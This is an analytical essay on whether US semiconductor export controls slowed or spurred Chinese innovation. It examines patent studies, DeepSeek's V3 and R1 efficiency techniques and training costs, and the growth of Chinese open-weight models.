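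Huawei is the usual example of a company that responded to sanctions with more research. Hayakawa and Yang report that its R&D spending rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, the year before BIS listed it, and to 161.5 billion in 2022. Spending grew about 19 per cent a year before the listing and 12 per cent a year afterwards. Growth might have slowed even more without the sanctions, or it might have slowed less, so the increase after 2019 does not by itself show that they made Huawei spend more.

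Controls could also narrow the gap between the two countries by weakening US firms. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines thirty leading semiconductor companies from the United States and allied countries, so it addresses this possibility rather than innovation in China. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased their R&D spending by 68 per cent over the following two years, compared with 27 per cent at the others. CSIS suggests that the affected companies were also those selling into the AI boom, which is probably the main reason for the difference. The figures give no sign that lost Chinese sales reduced research at these companies, but they cannot show how much the companies would have spent had they kept those sales.

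### Why the results differ

The two main studies measure different kinds of loss. The 2007 rule restricted particular products but left a firm's other American connections largely intact, so it could still buy uncontrolled US parts and work with US engineers. A firm on the Entity List needs a licence for almost everything it buys from the United States, and its American partners have reason to avoid it. Plausibly, losing a component prompts a firm to look for a replacement, and broad isolation makes that search harder. The chip controls of October 2022 are closer in form to the 2007 rule because they restrict products for the whole country, though many of the Chinese organisations that want the chips are also on the Entity List.

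The effect of controls on innovation also depends on whether firms can find substitutes. After 2007, Chinese firms could still buy from some foreign suppliers. Similarly, European exports of chipmaking machines rose after the United States restricted its own. A firm that can buy a second-best part keeps selling its products and has money for research. Without a substitute, it has a stronger motive to innovate but fewer resources to do it.

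Firms closer to the technical frontier coped better. Cao and colleagues found that the leading patent holders in each industry lost less than other listed firms, and that losses were smaller in sectors where Chinese firms already held a larger share of the most valuable international patents. Liu and colleagues found a larger increase in patenting among firms that had patented before 2007. Both results suggest that a company needs considerable knowledge of its own to replace what it used to import.

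The loss of US collaborators may also hurt less than it once did. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier research papers. Chinese papers' share of the matches rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. China had been ahead since 2021. It was also ahead in AI and semiconductors, though the United States kept a small lead in high-performance computing. Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting access to US science is becoming less effective. However, a shared phrase shows only that a Chinese scientist has written about an idea. It does not measure the practical know-how that a co-inventor brings. The United States was also still the origin of 41 per cent of the older ideas in Chinese patents in 2025.

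Some of the disagreement may come from using patents to measure innovation, because firms also consider markets and subsidies when deciding whether and where to file. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that US applicants filed 12 to 40 per cent fewer patents in China in restricted fields than in others, and that Chinese firms filed fewer abroad. A Chinese company that expects to sell less in America has less reason to pay for an American patent, even if its engineers are as inventive as before. The 14.0 per cent decline in Cao and colleagues' study may partly reflect this, because they judged quality only from international filings. The 9.9 per cent decline is less likely to, since it is based on first filings anywhere, including China.

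Even a perfect count of inventions would not measure pace, meaning how soon firms reach a given level of performance. Suppose a US rule stops a Chinese firm from buying an advanced American component, and the firm spends three years developing one that works nearly as well. Its R&D and patents rise, but its products are worse during those years. Liu and colleagues would correctly record more innovation, even though the rule had slowed the firm down.

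### From lost components to lost compute

Frontier AI developers need compute for research as well as for the final product. The manufacturers of 2007 could respond to losing a component by hiring engineers and testing alternatives. An AI developer needs chips to test its alternatives, so a chip shortage also makes that testing harder. More engineers can make up for some of this, but we can't infer how much from studies of machinery and electronics.

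We can at least see how large the response would have to be. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's capability depends on the product of physical compute, C, and the efficiency of the training method, E. If controls leave a developer with a share s of the compute it would otherwise have had, it reaches the same capability at the same time only if

E_with controls / E_without controls = 1 / s

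To compensate for having a quarter of the compute, a Chinese developer would need methods four times as efficient as those it would have had without the controls. Quadrupling last year's efficiency would not be enough, because methods improve anyway. We can't tell from the 41.3 per cent rise in patents after 2007 or the 9.9 per cent fall among listed firms whether Chinese AI developers could manage that. Jin and colleagues' study of code repositories and research topics is more relevant because it follows AI work directly.

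The finding about lost US collaborators is also hard to apply to AI. A ban on selling chips does not stop Chinese researchers from reading American papers, and much of the field's knowledge has been public. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 65.7 per cent of the foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) released in 2023 were open source. A Chinese developer may therefore keep much of its access to US ideas but lack the machines to try them at full scale.

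The supplier result carries over better, because Chinese chip designers are now in roughly the same position as the domestic suppliers in 2007, with customers who can no longer buy the foreign product freely. That study and the gains Cao and colleagues found in fields further up the chain suggest that the controls have pushed more Chinese research into AI chips and the equipment to make them, which would be a change of direction. It is less certain whether this research will yield enough good chips, because the chipmakers' own supplies are restricted, as FDD points out.

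A gain for the affected firms is not necessarily a gain for China, because all these studies compare some Chinese firms with others. If the importers of 2007 hired their extra inventors away from companies in the comparison group, the estimated effect would include both the importers' gain and the other companies' loss, even though the national total stayed the same. Engineers who can train frontier models or design AI chips are scarce, so competition for them could matter a good deal.

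Within two years of 2007, more firms had begun doing R&D, and suppliers' related patents stayed higher until the data ended in 2013. A similarly timed response to the recent controls could help Chinese AI developers in the long run but come too late for the models they were trying to train in 2023 or 2024. The controls might therefore delay Chinese models at first but make later ones arrive sooner.

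## DeepSeek V3 and R1: efficient training on weakened chips

A developer short of chips can keep up only by finding more efficient methods than it would otherwise have had. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known possible example. In December 2024 it released V3, a large language model that it reported training on 2,048 weakened Nvidia chips for $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, while commentators predicted that demand for AI chips would collapse.

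DeepSeek's parent company is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade and runs its own data centres. High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the chip controls, according to Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (CSIS, March 2025). Only four other Chinese companies had as many. High-Flyer's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek in 2023, so the company has no work from before the October 2022 rule to compare with its later work. But we can ask of each of its methods whether a company with unrestricted chips would have wanted it too.

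### The H800 and its slower links

V3 has 671 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes, but an H800 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so DeepSeek had to spread the model over many chips. During training, each chip constantly needs results from other chips. It does no useful work while it waits, so slow links between chips can waste much of their computing power.

A server of this type holds eight chips, joined by a fast link called NVLink. A slower network, InfiniBand, connects the servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), the company's paper on its hardware, reports that Nvidia cut NVLink from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 400 on the H800, so the same transfer takes 2.25 times as long. The 400 is the total for both directions; the link carries 200 gigabytes per second each way, or about 160 in practice, compared with 40 to 50 for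 an InfiniBand card. Nvidia also slowed the chip's high-precision arithmetic, but that hardly matters for AI training.

US government sources told CSIS that they had expected the export controls to force Chinese buyers back to the V100, a chip from 2017, and that they thought Nvidia would need years to design a new product for China. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses that let it switch off faulty parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to other chips and sold them as A800s. The H800 took only minor re-engineering. Officials understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not block the two chips until October 2023. Until then, Chinese firms had almost no reason to smuggle A100s or H100s on a large scale, because the legal versions were good enough.

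### How DeepSeek saved compute

In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token (a word or piece of a word). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses a small router to choose a few of them for each token. At each layer with experts, the router chooses 8 of 256, and one additional expert processes every token. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion calculations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Chinese model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama with 405 billion parameters.

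The mixture-of-experts design saves money on any chip. It also makes slow links a bigger problem, because a token's experts may be on different servers, and the system has to send the token to all of them and collect the results. DeepSeek found that its chips would spend about as much time communicating as calculating. It therefore probably didn't choose this design only to work around the H800's slow links.

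DeepSeek reduced the traffic by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers. If a token's eight experts were on eight servers, and sending the token to one server took time t, the transfers would take 8t. With the restriction they take at most 4t, and NVLink then passes the token to the right chips within each server. Zhao and colleagues present this as a design for the H800. But the restriction mainly saves InfiniBand traffic, and Nvidia had slowed NVLink. A company with H100s and the same InfiniBand cards would also have a reason to restrict tokens this way.

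**Multi-head latent attention.** To produce each new token, a language model looks back at the earlier ones. It keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a "key" and a "value", so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation and can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek compresses both lists into one much shorter list, c:

c = W₁h,  k = W₂c,  v = W₃c

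Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, k and v are the key and value, and the Ws are tables of numbers learned in training. The model stores c, plus a small extra key that records the token's position, and can recover k and v when needed. V3's cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with about 516 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. A 100,000-token conversation therefore takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

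The saving is in memory, mainly during inference, and Nvidia did not reduce the H800's memory. Memory is a bottleneck for everyone. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit calculating speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. An American company serving millions of users would want a smaller cache as much as DeepSeek does.

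Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force the system to round many small ones badly. To limit this, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time. It also found that the H800 added up 8-bit products too roughly, with errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits at regular intervals. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), prediction error in trials on two smaller models stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

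The controls didn't cause the rough addition, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a limit of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. 8-bit numbers halve the data that chips send out to the experts, which helps with slow links, but they also double the calculating speed, and that would be reason enough to use them on an H100.

**Overlapping communication with calculation.** If a chip first calculates and then communicates, a training step takes the sum of the two times. If it does both at once, the step takes only as long as the slower of them:

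one after the other: T = T_calc + T_comm
fully overlapped: T = max(T_calc, T_comm)

Calculating and transferring results took about equal time for V3, so overlapping them perfectly would nearly halve the length of a step. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, approaches this by pairing two batches of data at different stages, so that the chips can calculate for one while they transfer results for the other. DualPipe requires two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek also had to reserve some of each chip's processing units for managing the transfers, and had to write special low-level code for those units.

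Of the four, DualPipe comes closest to a response to slow links. But DeepSeek reports that it is also more efficient where communication is light, because it shortens the time chips spend waiting for their turn.

The H800's clearest effect was to steer DeepSeek away from tensor parallelism in training. Many developers use this technique, which splits a single multiplication among several chips and makes them exchange results very often. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided it because the limited NVLink speed made it inefficient. With H100s, the company might well have arranged the work differently. So the controls changed how DeepSeek divided its calculations among chips, but they explain much less of why it chose a mixture-of-experts model, a small cache or 8-bit arithmetic.

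### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each trillion took 180,000 chip hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run), for a total of 2.664 million chip hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Two shorter stages followed, one to teach the model to handle longer texts and another, called post-training, to teach it to follow instructions.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
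|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: added to V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and estimates about 2.5 million, close to the reported figure. V3 therefore seems to have needed about as much compute as is usual for a model of its size.

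The dollar figure is easier to misread. It is based on an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, and DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users. The total includes 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training, although CSIS lists post-training among the omissions. It does not include the training of the R1-type model from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3.

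Comparing $5.6 million with the billions that American AI companies spend in total therefore makes little sense. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the US developer Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, according to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. DeepSeek's total spending was also far higher than the cost of one training run. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, including 10,000 H100s that it could not have bought legally. Nobody has confirmed those numbers.

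R1 was cheap because it started from V3. DeepSeek improved the model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Simple rules then checked each answer, for example by comparing the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution. The training method scored each answer against the others:

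A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is the reward for an answer and A is how strongly training encourages it. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A is about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

DeepSeek had introduced this method to use fewer resources than the standard one, and it does not depend on how fast the chips are linked. During training, the score of R1-Zero, the first version, on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a total of 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s, excluding preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s.

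### Did the shortage cause the efficiency?

The best-known argument that US restrictions led Chinese developers to train more efficiently is Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which says that "Scarcity fosters innovation". It argues that developers with plenty of compute feel less pressure to use it well, while Chinese engineers look for better methods because they know they can't reach the top by adding more chips. On this argument, China will have both better methods and advanced chips once it can make such chips itself.

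Allen agrees that DeepSeek focused on efficiency gains suited to the H800 because that was the most attractive research open to it. But he points out that every leading AI company, American or Chinese, was already trying to use compute more efficiently and had a strong financial reason to do so. High-Flyer had focused on fast, efficient computing before DeepSeek existed, since a trading firm can make money by reacting slightly sooner than its rivals.

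The dates of the techniques support Allen. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the use of mixture-of-experts in models like DeepSeek's to a 2020 Google translation system. The French company Mistral used it in a language model in January 2024, the same month DeepSeek published its own version. Neither Google nor Mistral was under US chip controls. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, though Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier open model on V3's scale that used it. DeepSeek itself invented multi-head latent attention, which appeared in its V2 model in May 2024.

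In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, Liang said that invention began with a young researcher who had studied how attention methods were developing and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. This sounds like ordinary research, not a response to a particular chip. But Liang also said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get stronger models "with limited resources", so the shortage may have influenced which ideas the company supported.

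Allen's argument also has a gap, because a company can have a reason to save compute before controls and a stronger one afterwards. Without controls, a developer short of compute can buy chips or improve its methods, whichever is cheaper. If it can't buy more chips, better methods become more valuable. We would therefore expect the controls to increase efficiency research somewhat, so the test is whether DeepSeek went beyond the progress developers were making anyway.

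Amodei argues that V3's training cost was "on trend". He guesses that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much by the end of 2024. He also judged V3 weaker than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to halving the compute. Together, these estimates predict that V3 would cost about eight times less than Sonnet. Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and V3's $5.6 million is no more than eight times below that. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for tighter controls, and two of the numbers are his own guesses. However, Allen cites a similar estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, which puts improvements in methods at threefold a year.

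Liang gave a less favourable estimate of Chinese efficiency than either of them. In July 2024 he said that the best Chinese developers might need twice the compute of the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. CSIS, in its version of the remark, attributes the gap to using H800s instead of H100s, but in the translated interview Liang was talking about methods. If he was right, Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the leaders almost two years after the controls began. V3 may have closed much of that gap, but Liang's estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity had already made Chinese engineers more efficient than their foreign rivals.

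Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) make a similar argument about Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese technology company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, the still weaker chips that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule. Their paper, *Whack-a-Chip*, examines Tencent's published code and finds mixture-of-experts, a 16-bit number format that Google introduced, and Microsoft software for splitting a model among chips. It concludes that better software can defeat controls based on hardware thresholds.

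The code is good evidence that Tencent could train a strong model on chips it was allowed to buy, but American companies had developed several of the methods, so it is poor evidence that the controls produced them. Gupta and colleagues themselves note that US university laboratories use similar tricks because they can't get enough good chips either. A successful training run on H20s also doesn't show how much sooner Tencent could have finished on H100s. The company evidently still valued the stronger chips. It reported experiments on A100s for an image model, and a research team linked to it used H100s for a system that generates video games.

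### How short of chips DeepSeek was

Amodei and Allen both defend the controls, but they disagree about how short of resources DeepSeek was. Amodei, assuming the report of 50,000 Hopper chips was roughly right, writes that the company was not much worse off than American developers. If so, scarcity can't have been the main cause of its efficiency, but the controls can't have held it back much by then either. Allen stresses the shortage and cites Liang's remark in the July 2024 interview that DeepSeek was held back by the bans on shipping advanced chips, never by money.

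DeepSeek's hardware paper supports Liang. The company designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but according to Zhao and colleagues, it installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They don't specify which rules they mean, and DeepSeek may not have planned to fill the network. Still, its engineers say directly that regulation limited the size of their cluster, and they had little reason to make a political point in a technical paper.

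ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that, according to minutes of an investor meeting that leaked in July 2026, Liang said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and so needed Huawei's chips less than larger Chinese companies did. If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek's chip supply was better, at least by 2026, than the law alone would suggest.

### The same methods with more chips

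Even if the controls pushed DeepSeek to find some of its savings, they could still have slowed it down, because a company with V3's methods and more chips can train a better model, or train the same model sooner. With eight times as many chips, DeepSeek could at best have finished V3's main training in about a week instead of 54 days, or used eight times as much compute in the same time.

We can turn a shortage into a rough delay. Assume again that capability depends on physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Let s be the share of compute that a developer has left, m the factor by which scarcity improves its methods beyond what they would have been, and g the normal yearly improvement. If better methods are its only way to catch up, the delay in years is

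Δ = log(1 / (s × m)) / log(g)

With Amodei's guess of g = 4 and no extra efficiency (m = 1), a developer with half the compute falls six months behind, and one with an eighth falls 18 months behind. If scarcity made their methods twice as efficient (m = 2), the six-month delay would disappear and the 18-month delay would shrink to a year. The controls would speed a developer up only if m were greater than 1/s. These are illustrations rather than estimates of DeepSeek's delay, because we don't know how many chips it would have bought without the controls or how much of its efficiency resulted from them. But most of its main methods were worth using on any chip, which suggests that m was not far above 1.

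A shortage also makes it harder to improve m, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Zhao and colleagues write that full-scale tests of each technique were too expensive. DeepSeek therefore tested the techniques on smaller models, did a little tuning at large scale, and then combined them in a single full training run. This approach is sensible for any company, but one with more chips can test more ideas, and on models closer in size to the final one.

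Allen goes further, calling it "entirely possible" that China would have been ahead of the United States in AI without the controls. He bases this on Chinese firms' patents, research papers and spending on data centres before October 2022. But Chinese language models were roughly two years behind American ones then, so China would have had to catch up much faster than anyone has shown it could. Allen is right, though, that we cannot infer from DeepSeek's success with H800s what it would have achieved with unlimited H100s. He adds that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so those it did not sell to China went mostly to American buyers, which probably helped US developers.

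DeepSeek published its techniques in detail, so American developers could apply them to much larger stocks of chips. Amodei expects companies to spend the savings from efficient training on more capable models instead of buying fewer chips. A published method can therefore help DeepSeek reach a given capability sooner without narrowing its gap with the US frontier.

The shortage may also have limited how many people could use R1. After the model became popular, DeepSeek had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it more likely that DeepSeek lacked the capacity to meet demand. Any fast-growing service can run short of capacity, but DeepSeek could not simply order more of Nvidia's best chips.

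R1 also came at an unusually good time for a company with few chips. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, only in September 2024, and no developer was yet spending much on the reinforcement learning used to train such models. Amodei observes that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 then brought huge gains, so several companies with a strong base model could produce something similar. He expected this period to end quickly as developers increased their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. At that scale, a chip shortage would matter far more than it did for R1, whose reinforcement learning used only 512 chips for about twelve days.

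## Open models and research topics after the controls

DeepSeek let anyone download V3 and R1, and most leading Chinese developers now release models the same way. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, cites Epoch AI's count of open Chinese models, which grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. Chinese developers have also concentrated on making models cheap to run and on using them in factories, robots and consumer products. If the controls changed the direction of Chinese AI, these are the most likely places to see it, but Luong does not settle whether China preferred this course or took it out of necessity.

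### Copies of code around US measures

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Jin and colleagues that combined Chinese policy documents, a database of open-weight models, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, research preprints, their authors' company affiliations, and US patents. Most of these sources show trends over several years. The GitHub records are more useful for judging whether US measures caused a change, because they show what developers did within weeks of a measure.

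Jin and colleagues counted forks. A developer forks a repository, which holds a project's code, by copying it into their own account, usually to modify it. The study looks at the five weeks around each of four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised chipmaking in the United States, and the BIS rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each group of repositories it calculates

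Δ = (average forks per repository in a given week) − (average in the week before the event)

Across the four events, forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the China-associated series and by 0.012 in the US-associated one. That is about one extra copy a week for every seven repositories in the first series and one for every 83 in the second. To check that Chinese developers weren't simply busier on GitHub in those weeks, Jin and colleagues also compared language-model repositories with all the others:

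(Δ China, language models − Δ US, language models) − (Δ China, other − Δ US, other)

Comparing the two series removes the effect of anything that raised Chinese copying of all software by the same amount. The gap between them was widest around the time of the export controls, as we would expect if restrictions on compute caused it.

However, the study guesses a developer's country from the time of day, assigning forks up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in universal time, which GitHub's records use, the "Chinese" series includes the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York, while the American series is little more than US afternoons. Because the Chinese series covers 18 hours and the American one six, an equal rise in copying at every hour would make the Chinese figure three times the American one. The actual ratio is about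 twelve, so the crude split probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but 0.143 is not a reliable measure of how developers in China responded.

The baseline week is also a problem. China's National Day holiday runs from 1 to 7 October, so many Chinese developers were away in the week before the 2022 rule, and part of the rise afterwards may be people returning to work. The comparison with other repositories corrects for this only if the holiday reduces both kinds of copying equally. Copying after the December 2024 rule is hard to interpret because DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, and a strong new open model attracts copies regardless of what BIS does.

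ChatGPT can't explain the forks made in the five weeks after the October 2022 rule, because that period ended on 11 November and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. It is a much more serious rival explanation for what happened from 2023 onwards. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls the rule and ChatGPT "dual shocks" and describes how Chinese laboratories scrambled to produce their own models, many of them based at first on Meta's open-weight Llama. A Chinese start-up in 2023 would have had an obvious reason to copy language-model code even if it could have bought any chip it wanted.

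The first version of the study by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) made a causal claim in its title, *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*. The later version is more cautious and reports an association, which is as much as the fork counts can support.

### Research on saving compute

Jin and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six kinds of compute-saving work: compressing models, fine-tuning only a small part of a model, speeding up inference, cutting the cost of training, using less memory, and running models on phones and other small devices. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular task.) For each topic they calculated

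(China − US) in a given quarter − (China − US) in the third quarter of 2022

where China and US stand for the number of author contributions from each country. After the 2022 controls this figure rose for compression, cheaper fine-tuning, faster inference and small devices, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a shift in China's relative research emphasis.

But the formula uses counts instead of shares, so its result can rise without any change of emphasis. Suppose each country has 10,000 contributions in the baseline quarter, 1,000 of them on compression. Later China has 20,000 and the United States 12,000, with a tenth of each still on compression. The difference has risen from zero to 2,000 − 1,200 = 800. Chinese AI research did grow much faster than American research in these years. The data also begin in 2022, only three quarters before the rule, which is too short a period to show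 whether Chinese researchers were already moving towards these topics.

At least one of the six topics has little to do with a shortage of data-centre chips. Engineers shrink models to run on phones because phones have limited memory and computing power, and China's electronics companies would want such models under any export policy.

Some evidence also suggests that Chinese academics were not especially short of hardware. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines papers from leading conferences on language processing. Of those involving China, 30.4 per cent were in the top fifth of their year for reported GPU capacity, the highest share of any country. This makes scarcity a less convincing explanation for what university researchers study, but it is weak evidence about companies training frontier models, which need far more chips. The US share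 may also be lower because the American companies with the largest clusters now publish less of their research.

### Why Chinese firms publish their models

American developers, whose access to chips was not restricted, added 409 open models between 2022 and 2025, while Chinese developers added 305, according to the figures Luong uses. China's total grew faster in percentage terms because it started from a low base. But open models have outnumbered closed ones in China since 2023, whereas closed models have always been more numerous in the United States.

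Government policy partly explains why Chinese companies release open models. Beijing backed open source in its 2017 and 2021 plans, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the phrase "open source and openness" in Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech to the 2017 plan. But policy alone doesn't explain the companies' choice. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the state mostly encouraged openness without directly subsidising the developers, and that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support.

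Companies also had commercial reasons to release open models that did not depend on a chip shortage. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), whose main model was closed in 2024. Li said that after R1, Zhipu's leaders realised that publishing a model could make the company famous while it still earned money from its API, the paid service that runs the model on Zhipu's servers. Li added that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu had to be open to enter the US market. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025, and Meinhardt and colleagues see competition from other open models as a reason for the change. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) reports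 that the strategy was winning customers abroad by October 2026.

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists five possible explanations, several of which may be true at once. The simplest is that Chinese models cost much less to train than American ones, so a company gives up less by publishing them. If the controls made training more efficient, they could have encouraged openness indirectly, but DeepSeek's record suggests this effect was small.

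Inference provides a more convincing link between the controls and open release. Webster points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Once it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips, and the developer gains users without supplying the computing power. This would make open release more attractive to a company that can't buy enough chips.

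Some of the companies' choices fit this explanation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which have no large cloud business, publish their main models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, offered Qwen 3 Max and the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. But the pattern would be much the same without controls, because a cloud company earns money by running models and a start-up needs publicity. Webster thinks business reasons are the most likely explanation for Alibaba's decision on Qwen 3.6. Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8, and it sought a share of the revenue from outside firms that run them. Meta also published Llama, even though it faced no chip restrictions.

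Cheung and Wang go further and describe Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its compute deficit. Published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to a model, and they let the government and the army run it offline, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. These are good reasons for Beijing to favor open models now, but they don't show that it would have opposed or neglected them otherwise. The fear of being cut off is also older than the 2022 rule, as the ZTE and Huawei cases showed.

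Companies may also become less open for reasons unrelated to chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted a risk policy that sorts each new model into one of three levels by comparing it with existing models, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026). An internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model that at least matches the strongest open-weight model in a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. If it holds back a model under this policy, that will not be evidence that its chip shortage has eased.

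Openness could also affect pace, since companies that share models don't each have to pay for a full training run. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official releases with 1,792 models that other developers had derived from them. In every size class, the best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, and the gains were largest among small models. With so many derived models, some will score well by luck or because their developers tuned them to the tests. Still, the pattern suggests sharing does more for small, specialised models than for those at the frontier.

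### Efficiency and applied AI

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers care less about building an AI with general human-level abilities than about using AI throughout the economy, and that the industry as a whole concentrates on efficient models, wide adoption and physical machines. Chan attributes this to limited compute, limited capital and Beijing's priorities. Of these, the controls are directly responsible for only part of the limit on compute.

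Capital is a major constraint on Chinese AI development. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. Even without the controls, Alibaba's budget would have been less than a quarter of Microsoft's, and it would have had good reason to save compute. But the controls may themselves have reduced investment, because a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them. Liang's remarks about DeepSeek also suggest that capital doesn't limit every company.

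Chan thinks Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity". For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking stores its parameters as 4-bit numbers to make it cheaper to run. Chan acknowledges that American developers and chipmakers are also moving to 4-bit formats, so his claim is about how central efficiency work is in China. That is plausible, but his testimony gives only examples and doesn't measure how much effort each country devotes to this work.

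The controls contributed least to the emphasis on applied AI, because it began before them, with the 2017 plan, and China has the manufacturing base to put it into practice. The robot maker Unitree produced more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong that cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent by using AI to inspect products on video from high-definition cameras. Such systems need only small models, so the controls barely restrict this policy. They may even have reinforced it, since a shortage of compute makes small models relatively more attractive. Luong also argues that running these systems produces industrial data that American developers can't easily obtain.

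### Evidence that could separate the causes

A change of direction that the controls caused should be strongest where they reduced access to chips the most. Several comparisons could test this.

| Comparison | If the controls caused the shift | If it would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Similar Chinese companies with many or few chips | Those with few publish more weights and do more efficiency research | Little difference |
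| Chinese companies and foreign ones with similar budgets but free access to chips | Chinese companies go further | Little difference |
| Share of papers on saving compute, from well before 2022 | China's share rises faster after the rule than the earlier trend predicts | The earlier trend continues |
| Forks by developers with known locations, on many dates | Chinese forks jump only around US measures | Similar jumps on ordinary dates |

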